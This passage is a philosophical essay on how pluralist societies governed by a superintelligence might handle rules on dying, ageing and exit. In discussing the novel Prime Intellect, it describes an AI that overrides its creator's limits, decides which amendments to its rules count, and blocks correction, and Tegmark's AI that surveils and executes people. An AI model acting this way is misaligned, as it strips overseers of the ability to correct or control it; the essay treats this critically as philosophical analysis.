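For most of those years, she has little reason to hurry. If she likes the place, it makes sense at 30, and still at 60, to stay and leave later. A ticket takes a day, so she should ask for one at least two days before her eightieth birthday. If she asked on the last day, her flight would fall on the birthday itself. Waiting that long leaves her very exposed to bad luck. She may develop dementia at 78 and forget that she meant to go, or her relatives may keep her from the embassy for one weekend. Losing that weekend would kill her, whereas in the community that forbids dying it would only delay the woman of fifty by a weekend.

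UniGov's threat of punishment also protects members less than it seems to. Burning the city afterwards would not help the dead woman, and it would hurt many people who had no part in her death. To protect her, UniGov would have to act before the birthday. An officer could see each member alone during their last year, and again on the day, and treat anything short of a clear wish to die as a request for a ticket. The community might object that an official at the bedside spoils a death it regards as sacred. That is a real loss, but it is much less serious than killing somebody who had meant to leave.

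If most members left at 79, the rule would become an age limit on residence. The leavers would have taken over jobs and houses from people who died as the rule required, then declined to make room for anyone else. Alexander's case of the parents and the schools is analogous, so by his rules UniGov might tax the leavers. He points out that such a tax would make a lesbian who had fled a conservative Christian community support the people who oppressed her, and suggests that leavers like her could pay UniGov instead.

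That doesn't solve the problem for someone who left to stay alive. With life extension, she could owe the tax for centuries, and if her treatment is expensive, the tax might take the money she needs for it. It is also hard to see why she should owe anything for declining to be killed, particularly if she was born in the community and never agreed to the rule.

### When the unwanted information is that death is avoidable

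Two of UniGov's rules conflict if a community does not want to hear about life extension. Suppose the imagined family's community has a charter that keeps out all news of the treatment. The rule on outside information forbids anyone to broadcast that news there, but the rule on children requires the nine-year-old daughter to learn about the other communities.

Alexander gives the class to every child, whatever else they are taught, so for the daughter it overrides the charter. He leaves most of the content open, but a lesson that named the capital without saying that people there need not age would omit what matters most to her. The teacher therefore has to include this fact. The daughter will probably repeat it at home, so the community could hardly teach it to children and still keep it from adults.

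A less obvious weakness of the class is that it happens only once. The oldest members, who have the least time left, would therefore have the most outdated information. A woman who has to decide at 79 would be relying on a lesson she took at ten. If researchers found the treatment when she was 40, her teacher could not have mentioned it, and her elders have been free to keep the news out ever since.

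UniGov could repeat the lesson for adults about every ten years, and limit it to facts about staying alive and how to leave. This would break Alexander's promise that no community has to accept more outside contact than it wants. The promise seems worth breaking, because a person who has never heard of the treatment does not have effective exit, even if a ticket would arrive quickly. The community could still keep out films, advertising and arguments from outside.

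In a passage of *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?* (Ramsahoye, 2026), Aaron Aggarwal calls the general difficulty the "symmetry problem". Closed borders and information filters stop an aggressive outside culture from absorbing a community, but they also trap its members and suppress dissent. Lowering these defences lets members leave and dissent, but exposes the community to absorption. Aggarwal says it is an open question whether the defences can keep out some influences while admitting others.

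A fixed list of facts is about as selective as a defence can get, but a superintelligent teacher could probably word the same facts so that nearly every child left or nearly every child stayed. *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* argues that the atomic energy agency would lose its credibility in places like Iran if activists used it to promote feminism or gay rights there. UniGov would run the same risk if its class became a campaign against natural death. It could publish one short text and use it everywhere, so that parents could at least read what their children would hear.

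### Tech spheres and hidden strata

Another proposal for life after superintelligence would divide people by the technology they live with. Modern cities, the Amish and uncontacted tribes already exist side by side, and most people think it wrong to force new technology on those who don't want it. In future there could be many such "tech spheres", and people who live roughly as everyone did in 2020 might seem the way the Amish do now. Someone raised in that sphere, which has no anti-ageing medicine, could decide at 70 to move to the Moon and take rejuvenation therapy instead of dying of old age.

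This would suit the son, who could live as his parents do for another forty years before choosing. But under the proposal, moving to a more advanced sphere would probably be easier than moving back, because low-tech groups may refuse people from high-tech ones. If the son took the treatment and regretted it, he might never be allowed home, even if he could stop taking it. He couldn't try it for a year and be sure of returning, and his parents might lose him decades before they died.

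The proposal also raises the question of whether a sphere could refuse "spoilers". Its inhabitants might want to make scientific discoveries for themselves, so the superintelligences would not tell them the answer to a famous mathematical problem, or even whether it had one. This seems harmless in mathematics, but the cure for ageing is also a scientific discovery, and a sphere that asked not to hear about it would take away the choice that the 70-year-old is supposed to have. The adults would at least have chosen their ignorance, but their children would not have, and they couldn't ask about a cure they had no reason to suspect existed.

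*Stratified Utopia* goes further and makes such ignorance part of the design. It describes a universe arranged in layers, with familiar human life near the Earth and stranger ways of living further out. The innermost layer is much like the present world without its worst cruelties. Two layers out, people live for centuries. "Firewalls" stop people in the inner layers from learning about the outer ones, partly to keep ordinary human concerns from seeming trivial. One reader asked whether anybody who wanted to live for ever would have to leave the Earth. The reply was that this seemed a plausible bargain, though nobody would need to leave if the traditional inhabitants didn't mind having immortal neighbours.

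*Stratified Utopia* concedes that the firewalls are unjust to people at the lower levels, who have worse lives for the sake of values such as tradition and freedom. As a remedy, it proposes that people who die at a lower level move up to a higher one, in a new body or as a computer upload, if they would endorse this on reflection. Those who believe that death should be final would stay dead.

This would remove the deadline that makes a required death so dangerous. The woman with dementia would not have to remember the embassy or even know it existed. Her community would see her die at 80, as its rule requires, and she would wake up somewhere else.

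Somebody still has to judge what a person would endorse on reflection, and the answer depends heavily on when in that person's life the judge asks. A newborn who has been taught nothing would presumably choose more life almost every time, while an adult brought up to honour a natural death often would not. In doubtful cases the system should move people to the higher level, since they can still ask to die there if that level allows it. Their families would suffer, because the firewall would stop a son who was moved from telling his parents that he was alive, and they would mourn him needlessly.

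*Stratified Utopia* puts the chance of anything like this layered arrangement at about 5 per cent. The secret rescue also depends on a system that can intercept every death. The people it rescues have never heard of this system, so they can't hold it to account.

### Who would run UniGov?

One online critic of Alexander's essay argues that the communities would not last. Even strict people tend to make exceptions for themselves, so any quarrel or approaching punishment would send members off to found new islands, until most communities had only one or two people. Required death at 80 would test this severely, since even keen supporters may change their minds as they near that age. The critic also sees an opposite pressure, because a self-sustaining community has to be large to produce modern goods, and people will put up with oppression to keep them. Life-extending medicine could be the most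 important of those goods. If only three communities were big enough to make it, they could attach almost any conditions to it, and a free ship out would be of little use to anyone who wanted to live.

The critic mainly objects that a story in which a wizard supplies empty land implies nothing about the real world. A defender of the essay replied that no model applies completely to the real world, and that a good one picks out something that helps people make decisions. Another said that Alexander's model helps people judge whether a change, such as California or Texas seceding from the United States, would be a step in the right direction. The critic was not persuaded, arguing that compulsory training for every dog would make sense in a world where all dogs were seven feet tall, but that this is no reason to require it in ours.

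A superintelligence would make the story more realistic, since it could provide the flights, the embassies and the protection, though not the empty islands. It would also make the critic's question of who controls UniGov more important. Alexander says that most people pay its taxes happily, because they are proud of the Archipelago and it protects their communities from pressure to conform. But he doesn't explain how anyone comes to govern it, who writes the children's lessons, or whether the taxpayers have a say. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* considers a private company whose AI becomes a world government in practice. By default, that AI would be loyal either to the chief executive, which would probably lead to autocracy, or to the company's governing structure, which would leave power with the largest shareholders. Either way, a few unelected people would decide whether anyone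 could die in the capital and what the daughter's teacher told her about ageing.

Communities would also have to tolerate one another. The website Meaningness identifies universalism, the idea that meanings must be the same for everyone everywhere, as the main ideological obstacle to an archipelago. Universalism is hard to give up when the rules concern death. Someone who thinks that killing people at 80 is murder won't take much comfort in its happening only on another island. The reply that everyone there is free to leave is strong for people who moved there at 40 but weaker for those who grew up there, and how much weaker depends on how well the class works.

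### Viatopia

More recent planning for life after superintelligence has mostly avoided describing a finished society. William MacAskill is a philosopher at Forethought, a research organisation that studies rapid AI progress. His *Viatopia* (January 2026) proposes aiming for an intermediate state, a *viatopia*, which may be far from ideal but from which society can steer itself towards a nearly ideal future. MacAskill rejects detailed utopias because later generations have often found them horrifying. He also thinks solving urgent problems one at a time is not enough, because superintelligence will bring many huge problems at once and people will need some way to choose between them.

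MacAskill suggests that a viatopia would have what is useful whatever people later decide to aim for, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, and a very low risk of catastrophe. It would also keep many different futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn it. He leaves its concrete form to later essays and does not say that it would consist of separate communities.

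Ramsahoye connects the idea of a utopia made of many utopias with Nozick and Alexander. He thinks it has come closer than any other idea to a consensus among people who write about a good future with advanced AI, and he places it one stage after viatopia. He would have a democratic world federation protect the freedom to enter communities as well as leave them. Protecting entry would fill the gap in Alexander's rules that could leave the woman of fifty with nowhere to die. Ramsahoye would also allow non-violent intervention against a regime that traps its members. He does not discuss a regime that kills its members at 80 but lets anyone leave at 79, and his "minimum liberal standards", which stress freedom of exit and entry, don't obviously rule it out.

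*Viatopia* does not mention ageing or rules on dying, and its advice to keep options open is ambiguous when applied to them. MacAskill means the options of a whole society, which could keep every future open even if each of its members had to die at a set time. If the advice applied to individuals, it would count heavily against required death, which ends all of a person's options. It would give less clear support to a ban on dying, because a ban also removes an option. Charbel Raphael, who would combine viatopia with many small local experiments, wants organisations that build superintelligence to promise reversibility and no irreversible lock-in. Those promises are about institutions. Applied strictly to individuals, they would forbid assisted dying because death is irreversible, but forbidding it would permanently lock in anyone who wanted to die.

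MacAskill would rather not have a single power above everyone. In the interview *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026), he argues that any single actor probably has mistaken moral views and would be less likely to correct them without equals to argue with. He compares viatopia to the convention that wrote the US Constitution, because viatopia would fix how decisions are made and leave the outcomes open. A world of communities with different rules on dying could likewise protect the right to leave from the start, and let people revise waiting periods and age requirements as they learned more.

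But people would go on dying while they learned. MacAskill asks whether society should speed up AI to cure disease sooner, or slow down and become wiser and safer first. A twenty-year pause might be a small loss for humanity as a whole. The son, at 26, would probably survive it, but a woman of 79 who wanted to live probably would not.

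## Superintelligences that set the universal rule: Tegmark's sectors and Prime Intellect

Nozick and Alexander each put a central power above their communities without explaining who or what would run it. The physicist Max Tegmark puts a machine in that role in *Life 3.0* (2017). He sketches twelve futures that might follow the race to build advanced AI and asks readers which they would want. In the "benevolent dictator" scenario, a single superintelligence rules the world, and most people are glad that it does.

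### Two tiers of rules

In Tegmark's scenario, the AI has ended poverty and disease, and nobody has to work. Everyone wears a bracelet or an implant through which it can watch, punish, sedate or execute them. It aims to work out what utopia looks like, given the preferences that evolution has written into human genes, and then to build it. It has a subtle idea of human flourishing and doesn't simply put everyone on a morphine drip.

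Because people want different things, the AI has divided the Earth into sectors. There is one for learning, one for art and one for parties. In the traditional sector people grow their own food without fear of famine, and there are many pious sectors for different religions. Travel is so fast that someone can study physics all week in one sector and spend the weekend in another.

The AI's universal rules include bans on harming other people, making weapons and trying to build a rival superintelligence. Each sector can then add local rules that express its own morality. Some pious sectors have many local rules, and the residents of a libertarian sector are proud to have none.

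The AI carries out every punishment, even for breaking a local rule, because a human who punished another human would break the universal ban on harm. Someone who breaks a local rule can choose between the prescribed punishment and permanent banishment from the sector. In Tegmark's example, two women fall in love in a sector that punishes homosexuality with prison. They can go to jail or leave and never see their old friends again unless the friends leave too. People in the prison sector, where the AI retrains offenders, have no such choice, and some offenders receive an instant death penalty instead. The AI gives all children a basic education, which teaches them about humanity as a whole and about their freedom to visit or move to other sectors.

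In Alexander's Archipelago, communities govern themselves, and UniGov has to find out that someone is stopping a member from leaving before it can act. Tegmark's AI sees everything, so no elder could lock a member in. But it also enforces every local rule, however cruel. If a sector had a rule on dying, the AI itself would kill people or keep them alive.

### Is it harm to help someone die?

Tegmark doesn't say how anyone in this world dies. The AI repairs bodies with nanotechnology, and it could presumably reverse ageing too. Tegmark recalls a Julian Barnes story in which a man spends aeons in a heaven that grants his every desire and finally asks for annihilation. He writes that many people under the dictatorship come to find their lives just as empty, but he doesn't say whether the AI would grant the same request.

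Whether a sector may allow assisted dying depends on how the superintelligence interprets the universal ban on harming other people. If a doctor who helps a patient die at her own request has harmed her, assisted dying is forbidden in every sector, because local rules can add to the universal ones but can't relax them. The ban would not cover someone who acted alone. Forbidding only assisted deaths may be the worst result, since a person acting alone would have no doctor, no company and nobody to notice if the wish to die was temporary.

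If the doctor has done no harm, each sector can decide for itself, and the AI has to permit or cause deaths wherever the local rule calls for them. The ban on harm would not stop the AI, because the ban applies to people and the AI already executes offenders.

The AI can't choose between these readings by looking up the definition of "harm". To permit sports like rugby, it must already allow some injuries that people agree to. Whether agreement can also excuse a death depends on whether death is ever good for the person who dies, which the communities disagree about. The AI's goal may also influence its answer. Evolution gave people a strong fear of death, whereas the belief that a decent person accepts death at seventy comes from upbringing. An AI that derives its idea of utopia from human genes would probably give more weight to the fear.

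### What the AI would do in each community

If the AI decides that a death the person wants is not harm, it would have little to enforce in a sector that lets members die on request. It would check that the wish was genuine and settled, then either help the person die or let a willing doctor do so.

A ban on dying is harder for a sector to enforce, because Tegmark's AI punishes people after they break a rule and cannot punish someone who has died. It would have to stop the person beforehand, then offer her the usual choice between the sector's penalty and banishment. Banishment would send her somewhere that lets her die, so the ban would act only as a delay, as in the Archipelago. Because banishment is permanent, someone who acts in a crisis could never return, although she is probably more likely to recover and want to return than a member who moves away calmly before breaking any rule,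 who can come back. The sector could avoid this by prescribing something mild, such as a month of treatment and company, which many people would prefer to exile.

In the imagined family's community, which refuses life extension, the AI has to withhold a treatment it could give at any moment. The universal ban permits this as long as the ban covers only what people do to one another. But the son could fly to another sector on Saturday, take the treatment and be home for work on Monday. If the local rule covers only what people do inside the sector, he hasn't broken it, and the rule amounts to a ban on local clinics. If the rule is that everyone who lives there must age, he breaks it by coming home, and the AI would let him choose between punishment and exile.

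His parents could have the opposite problem. Tegmark says that nobody in any sector need worry about disease. Old people mostly die of diseases, such as cancer, heart disease and pneumonia. If the AI cured all of these everywhere, the parents could hardly die of old age, and a universal health policy with no provision on death would have abolished their community's rule. The community could keep its rule only if patients were free to refuse the cure.

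In a sector that requires death at seventy, the AI would carry out the deaths or at least supervise them. A member who refused would be breaking a local rule, so the AI would have to let her leave rather than die. An enforcer that followed Brian Barry would do the same. For a member who could no longer understand the choice, the default should be exile, because the AI could reverse it later.

If the AI decides instead that every assisted death is harm, only the community that forbids dying is sure to keep its rule. The family's community survives only if the AI does not count letting someone grow old as harm.

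### Why no universal rule is neutral

Neither banning death nor letting each person decide would give an enforcer a universal rule that favours none of these communities. A ban favours the community that already has one. Letting each person decide sounds more neutral, but it is the first community's rule, and if it applied everywhere, the other communities could keep their own rules only for people who agree with them.

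The choice between punishment and exile comes closer, since it applies the same procedure to every community. Its effects still differ, because some rules on dying would drive out far more members than others.

In another of Tegmark's futures, "gatekeeper", the superintelligence's only aim is to prevent anyone from building another superintelligence. It doesn't care what else people do and would not even stop them from going extinct. This is about as close as an enforcer could get to having no rule on dying, so all four communities could keep their own rules. But like any enforcer that doesn't intervene, it would let whoever was already in control decide each dispute.

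Philosophers often distinguish rules with neutral aims from rules with neutral effects. No universal rule on dying can have neutral effects, but one could perhaps have neutral aims if the enforcer adopted it to let people go their own way, and not because it thought life better than death or the reverse. Even then, the rule would assume that a person's present wish outranks the community's, which the elders of a community that requires death would deny. The enforcer has to take a side on that, and the person whose life is at stake has the best claim to its support.

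Universal rules on other subjects can also affect which rules on dying people choose. Tegmark's AI limits births, which some groups resent. Suppose it allows each sector a million residents. A full sector where everyone dies at 80 can have about 12,500 births a year, while one where nobody dies can have births only to replace people who leave. A couple who badly want children might therefore choose a community that requires death, whatever they think about dying. If the AI instead allows every couple two children, the first sector stays roughly the same size, while the second grows without limit, adding another generation every thirty years or so.

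### A ruler that lets nobody die

In *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a novel written in 1994, Roger Williams imagines a superintelligence that has permanently settled the question. A programmer called Lawrence builds a series of computers that obey Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. Under the First Law, a robot may not harm a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey people and the Third to preserve itself, but both give way to the First. Unlike Tegmark's ban on harm, which doesn't mention inaction, Lawrence's version makes letting someone die a breach in itself.

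The trouble begins with a minor dispute over a television appearance. After a gunman disrupts it, Lawrence's newest machine, Prime Intellect, refuses to take part if he goes back on stage. Lawrence is willing to run the risk and threatens to order it to cooperate, but it replies that it can't, so his consent to the danger makes no difference. He is annoyed but mostly proud, because the safeguard works.

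Prime Intellect then discovers how to move and reshape matter at will, and Lawrence hurries to add three limits. It accepts that changing a person's body or position without permission, or interpreting the contents of a person's mind to predict what they will do, is a serious breach of the First Law, second only to causing a death. It rejects the third limit, a ban on using technology on a person's surroundings without permission, because this conflicts with something Prime Intellect is already doing under the First Law. In a hospital nearby, the heart of a 106-year-old woman called Caroline Hubert has stopped. Prime Intellect restarts it, removes her cancer and begins to repair the damage of old age, without anyone having asked her. The limit on changing people's bodies was supposed to protect her from this, but the duty to prevent a death apparently outranks it.

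Lawrence considers cutting the power while that might still work, but can't bring himself to do it. By then it is too late to govern Prime Intellect in any other way, because it decides which amendments to its rules are valid.

In the world that follows, people can have almost anything they want except death. The novel's entry on Fandom, a site for fan-written encyclopaedias, describes a "Death Contract" that Prime Intellect reluctantly allows. Under this contract, Prime Intellect doesn't rescue the person from danger until the instant of death, and then returns them to life, free of pain. Caroline came up with the idea and is the "Queen" of the people who use the contract for sport.

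These people have leaders, customs and a shared view of death, so they are a community in most important ways. But they can't offer anyone a real exit. The First Law applies to each person wherever they are, and by this stage Prime Intellect stores everyone and everything as data. A person who moves to another group is still under the same rule on dying. The contract lasts only as long as Prime Intellect is willing to honour it, and nobody can take a dispute about it elsewhere.

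In his later commentary, *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, Williams mentions characters who rewire themselves to be permanently happy. He thinks they have stopped existing, although the machine still runs them. They may have come closest to leaving, apparently because Prime Intellect doesn't regard this as dying. Williams also suspects that people who live forever and keep growing would sometimes have to shrink again, through gradual forgetting or a periodic reset. An enforcer that banned death would have to decide whether erasing two hundred years of someone's memories was also a kind of death.

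At the end, Lawrence and Caroline find themselves in an empty world, apparently mortal again, and another day of life becomes worth working for because they can't be sure of getting it. But Williams suggests that they may still be inside Prime Intellect, which may have arranged this as a better way to keep them happy, and they would have no obvious way to find out.

The story shows how much a few words in a universal rule can matter when a very powerful system applies them literally. But a novel can't show how a real system would behave, and Williams himself considers Prime Intellect badly designed. He writes that its rules don't separate short-term tasks from the purposes that should govern them, and that they respond mainly to people's immediate desires. He thinks Lawrence's real failure was to build a machine that stops him from fixing what is wrong.

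### Freedom at a ruler's discretion

Suppose Tegmark's AI is much kinder than that, and has let everyone leave who asked to and never refused a settled wish to die. According to the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit, its subjects would still be unfree. For Pettit, people are free to the extent that nobody has the power to interfere arbitrarily in their affairs, whether or not anyone uses it. The opposite condition is *domination*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* explains his view with the example of a slave whose kind master mostly leaves him alone. If freedom only meant that nobody interferes, this slave would be fairly free, and would become freer as he learned to keep his master in a good mood, which seems wrong.

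The son is in the slave's position if he can leave only because the enforcer currently lets him. So is a sixty-year-old woman who is counting on being able to have an assisted death at ninety if she needs one, because she has to hope that the enforcer won't change its mind for thirty years.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's argument to superintelligence. A government's power is compatible with freedom if the government has to justify itself to its citizens and they can check it when it doesn't, as a last resort by overthrowing it. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. Sparrow also expects people to spend their lives trying to please it, much as pets please their owners. Something similar happens in Tegmark's scenario, where people who want more freedom don't say so because challenging the AI would be suicidal. A member of a pious sector might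 be just as reluctant to tell the AI that its rule on dying was wrong.

The best reply is that power stops being arbitrary once fixed, publicly known limits control it. Lovett (2012), in *What counts as arbitrary power?*, argues that whether power is arbitrary depends on procedure, not substance. On this view, the rules must be effective, known to everyone concerned, and stable even when circumstances change a great deal. Suppose the builders of the superintelligence publish a rule that it must take any adult who asks twice, thirty days apart, to a community willing to admit them. If the machine reliably follows this rule, the son can leave by right and doesn't need its favour.

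No outside power could make a single superintelligence keep to such limits, so its builders would have to build them in. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that advanced AI could make goals and values extremely unlikely to change, even over millions or billions of years, by storing them in many places and correcting errors digitally. Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence, and wonders whether a machine unable to form certain desires would count as an agent. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, answers the second doubt by noting that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun but are still agents. If the machine were equally incapable of wanting to hold the son captive, he would be at least as secure as anyone has been under a constitution. It is uncertain whether builders could achieve this, and they would have to do it before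 the machine became powerful, which Lawrence did not do.

Fixed limits can also be the wrong ones. The Three Laws were public and Prime Intellect could not break them, so by Lovett's test much of its power was not arbitrary, yet nobody could die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that people whose lives were regulated in every detail by known rules would be free from arbitrary power but have hardly any choice. The Three Laws also left Prime Intellect to judge what counted as harm, and it saw far more harm than Lawrence had expected. The limits on an enforcer should therefore specify exactly what it must do when someone asks to leave or to die, because an instruction to do no harm leaves too much open to interpretation.

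On another account, power is arbitrary unless the people it affects control it. In Pettit's example, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. When Bob refuses her tonight, he doesn't dominate her, because he is following her own instructions. A waiting period for an assisted death could work the same way. If a woman sets a one-year wait while she is well, an enforcer that holds her to it acts as Bob does. If the enforcer imposes the year itself, it needs another justification, such as the danger of an irreversible mistake. The example also doesn't support holding someone to a promise never to die, because Andrea can have her keys back tomorrow.

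*The Solved World*, an essay about benevolent superintelligence, would find all of this inadequate. It calls the parts of life that such a machine deliberately leaves to people "enclosures", however large and comfortable they are. The criticism is fair where the machine has decided how much freedom to grant. It is weaker where people wrote the limits before the machine had any power, although everyone born later would live under limits they never agreed to.

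Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence might dominate people but doubts that this would always be bad. Parents dominate their children, and removing their power to do so would deprive the children of care and intimacy that matter more. Luck would settle for "optimal" freedom, the most that people can have under a ruler that interferes only when interfering is right, but isn't confident that a superintelligence would be such a ruler. This standard helps with clear cases, such as a community that kills members who are trying to leave, but it doesn't help much with a ban on dying. Elders who forbid death are sure that it is right to stop someone who wants to die, while the neighbouring community is equally sure that stopping them can be wrong. The ruler would have to know which of them was correct before deciding whether to interfere.

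### What a right to die asks of the enforcer

If the published limits included a right to die, they would have to define the enforcer's duty to someone who used it. The enforcer might have to help, or only to let the person and a willing doctor go ahead, or only to refrain from pursuing someone who had escaped.

The enforcer's duty not to pursue people who leave matters more than it seems. The enforcer would only have to leave alone those who reached another community, and a community that forbids dying could still try to stop its members from leaving. The Death Contract shows why the duty matters. Prime Intellect stands aside until the moment of death, then goes after the person and brings them back. Its standing aside is useless to someone who wants to be dead unless it also promises not to pursue them.

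An enforcer that could restore the dead would find that promise hard to keep, because it would be giving up the power to correct a mistake. It could ask each person in advance whether it may keep a record of them for ten years, to use only if evidence emerged that another person had pressured them into asking to die. Anyone who refused would run a greater risk that a mistake could not be corrected, as everyone who dies does today.

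It may be enough for an AI to stand aside where a person can look for a doctor who is willing to help, but not in Tegmark's world if the AI treated assisted dying as harm and stopped every human from providing it. Its promise not to interfere would then be of little use, especially to someone too ill to act alone. In that case, the AI should either help or let others help.

A duty to help has its own dangers. Members of a community that forbids death would live under a ruler that, in their eyes, killed people. An AI that could predict what makes people want to live or die might also produce the requests it then granted, the problem of designed wants that Nozick tried to rule out. Williams doubts that even a machine like Prime Intellect would be infallible, and he points out that its mistakes could do more damage the more powerful it is. A patient who distrusts one doctor can ask another,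 but there may be no independent second opinion under a single superintelligence.

The enforcer should therefore take as small a part as it can in helping people die. In communities that permit assisted dying, it could exempt doctors from the ban on harm once a patient's wish was settled, and help the patient itself only where no doctor was available. It would owe everyone, including people who had left a community that forbids death, the promise not to pursue them.

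People who want to live need more than this. The son gains nothing from an enforcer that just stands aside, because ageing will kill him unless somebody gives him the treatment. If others can make it, the enforcer may only have to protect his journey to them. If the enforcer has the only supply, or has forbidden everyone else to make it, it owes him the treatment because he cannot get it from anyone else. It may owe help to someone who wants to die for the same reason.

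## A colony that requires death at a fixed age: Trollope's The Fixed Period

Prime Intellect let nobody die, whereas the law in Anthony Trollope's novel *The Fixed Period* (1882) requires everyone to die before they turn sixty-eight. The story takes place in 1980 on Britannula, an island republic a day's voyage from New Zealand. The first man due to die would rather live, and Britain sends a gunboat to stop the law from being carried out. The narrator is John Neverbend, the president who promoted the law, and he writes while the British are carrying him off to England.

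### The law and the first man due

A few hundred settlers, nearly all of them young, founded the colony after a quarrel over New Zealand's public debt. About thirty years before the story opens, Britain let them govern themselves, and the Fixed Period was the first thing their Assembly discussed. Neverbend suggested sixty as the age and met with silence. Others wanted seventy, eighty or even eighty-five, and they settled on sixty-seven and a half. Each person would enter a "college" at sixty-seven, give up all control of their property, and die within the year in a warm bath, with their veins opened under morphine. Colonists already over fifty-five could opt out. Neverbend argued that the law would spare old people poverty and decline, and would save about £50 a head, which he thought would come to £1 million a year once the colony had a million people.

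Gabriel Crasweller, a rich sheep farmer and Neverbend's closest friend, is first on the list. He is healthy and runs his farm as well as ever. He must enter the college on 30 June 1980 (an earlier chapter gives the 13th), but a year beforehand he starts claiming to be a year younger than the records show. The men due after him also resist. Barnes pretends to be mad, the grocer Tallowax threatens to defend himself with a carving knife, and the lawyer Exors disputes the law. The Assembly still reaffirms the law, by a majority of fifteen in a House of eighty-five.

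Crasweller eventually drops the lie and agrees to go, because he gave his word. On the day, a crowd stops his carriage, and a lieutenant from the gunboat *John Bright* forbids him to go further. Neverbend's son Jack, who wants to marry Crasweller's daughter Eva, had asked for help through an English cricketer whose uncle was a minister. Britain then annexes the island, repeals the law and removes Neverbend.

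### What the vote settled

A person could consent to such a law when the community votes for it, when they join the community or come of age, or when their death is due. The vote is poor evidence of what any one person accepted. Crasweller voted for seventy-five, but the majority set the limit more than seven years lower. Nearly all the voters were decades younger than the limit, and Neverbend thinks no assembly would pass the law unless a large majority of its members were under forty. He had also stopped members from using the word "murder" and spoke of "depositing" people, so the voters may never have pictured what they were voting for.

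It is also unclear how much Crasweller promised, since most of the evidence comes from Neverbend, who wants to hold him to it. Wilkes, in *The Implications of the Cricket Match in Anthony Trollope’s The Fixed Period* (2019), calls Neverbend an unreliable narrator. Neverbend tells Crasweller that they have always agreed completely, but he admits to the reader that Crasweller used to avoid the subject of his own death and talk about some future time. Eva says that her father was never enthusiastic about the scheme and went along with a persuasive friend.

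Readers have disagreed about how seriously Trollope meant the proposal. According to NYU's medical humanities site, critics called the book "essentially ghastly" and "an elephantine attempt at a joke". Trollope is supposed to have said that he meant every word. *Death by appointment*, an essay in the British Medical Journal, calls his purpose satirical, and Rogers (1999), in *The Fixed Period: Trollope’s ‘Modest Proposal’*, likens the book to Jonathan Swift's mock plan for eating the children of the poor. But people were seriously debating euthanasia at the time. Reeves (2017), in *Euthanasia and (D)evolution in Speculative Fiction*, describes an 1870 essay by Samuel Williams, who wanted doctors to give an easy death to patients in hopeless pain, partly because their lives were no longer of use to others. If the book is satire, readers have reason to distrust Neverbend's account of what his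 friend agreed to, but his argument about promises still needs an answer.

### Should a promise made in health bind?

Neverbend thinks people judge a rule about death best when they are well and the date is far off. As the date approaches, fear overrides their judgment, and anyone would beg for another year and then another. People who have become infirm won't admit it, so the law can't wait for each person to say the time has come. He also believes old age makes people selfish, and he expects to become selfish himself. The younger person should therefore decide for the older one. He can't make an exception for Crasweller, because he would then have to excuse Barnes and Tallowax, and the law would lapse.

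This argument has some merit, since people do sensibly protect themselves against moments of weakness, as Andrea did when she gave Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard. But it works only if there is some reason to think the later judgement is worse, and Crasweller's mind is as good as it ever was. He says that he assented "before the feeling of my fate had come near to me". He also has things to live for that he couldn't have known about, such as Eva, who is about twenty-three and was born several years after he accepted the law. Neverbend puts every refusal down to weakness, so no refusal could persuade him that the promise was a mistake.

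The other colonists would have little to complain of if Crasweller backed out, because nobody has yet died under the law trusting him to take his turn. Neverbend would lose his life's project, but Crasweller would die if he kept his promise. Crasweller must therefore still consent when he dies, as he would have to under the contracts to die that Nozick's views seem to permit.

Such consent is hard to check. Crasweller gets into the carriage without a struggle. If an official had asked whether he was going voluntarily, he would probably have said yes, since he had sworn to keep his word "even to save my life". When the lieutenant suggests that Crasweller might insist on going, Crasweller answers at once, "Nothing of that kind." By then somebody else had stopped the carriage, so he could say what he wanted without breaking the promise himself. An official would need to see him alone, tell him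 that the promise no longer bound him, and only then ask whether he wanted to die.

Poverty can distort the answer too. Graybody, who looks after the empty college, is a ruined man of Neverbend's age. He says it would be good to be deposited at fifty-eight, and he might well say so again on the day. But he has no money and owes his home and salary to Neverbend. An official could hardly rely on his answer without first offering him a decent life somewhere else.

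Crasweller makes one complaint that counts against waiting periods. He says that a year in the college, with a known date of death at the end, would have driven him mad, and that he could have borne immediate death more easily. A waiting period protects someone who can call off the death at any point, but only adds a year of dread for someone who can't.

### What Britain was entitled to do

Britain abolished the law and ended the island's independence. It could instead have guaranteed a passage out to anyone who wanted one, or only confirmed that each person who died had consented.

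Britain did have good reason to do more than rescue one man. When the new governor asks Neverbend what he will do once the gunboat leaves, he says he will carry out the law at once. He later doubts that he could have killed Crasweller, but the British could not have known that. Several islanders had also asked for help.

Neverbend objects that Britain had recognised the colony's independence and that Britain, unlike Britannula, hangs people. He adds that the British prime minister is seventy-two and the colonial secretary sixty-nine, so both would be dead under the law they stopped. These are fair points about Britain's motives and consistency, but they don't give Crasweller a reason to die.

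The better objection is that Britain took far more power than it needed. Many of the islanders who gathered in the town hall were glad that the law had gone, but hardly any were pleased to lose their self-government. Wilkes suggests that the annexation was possible because they had never stopped looking to England as the mother country. Britain also had time to try something narrower. Crasweller was still on his way into the college, and his death was up to a year off. The Colonial Office knew this, since it mentioned the year's delay in its letter of 15 May 1980 and wrote that the governor would arrive in ample time to prevent any bloodshed. The governor could have forbidden the colony to kill anyone who refused, left a few officials to enforce this, and let the islanders keep their republic.

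Confirming that each person consented to die would have interfered least with the colony. The college could have stayed open for anyone who still wanted to die at sixty-seven, as Neverbend says he does. But the officials checking consent would have needed the power to stop a death, and somebody would have had to back them up for as long as the law lasted.

Crasweller more or less had a guaranteed passage out of the colony already. Boats sailed to New Zealand six days a week, and the government of New South Wales opposed the law and would not have sent him back. Neverbend had thought of a writ to stop people from leaving but was reluctant to use it. Crasweller could even have put his farm in trust and lived in Sydney on the income. He stayed because he loved the place and had given his word, so the offer of a ticket would probably not have saved him, though a private conversation might have.

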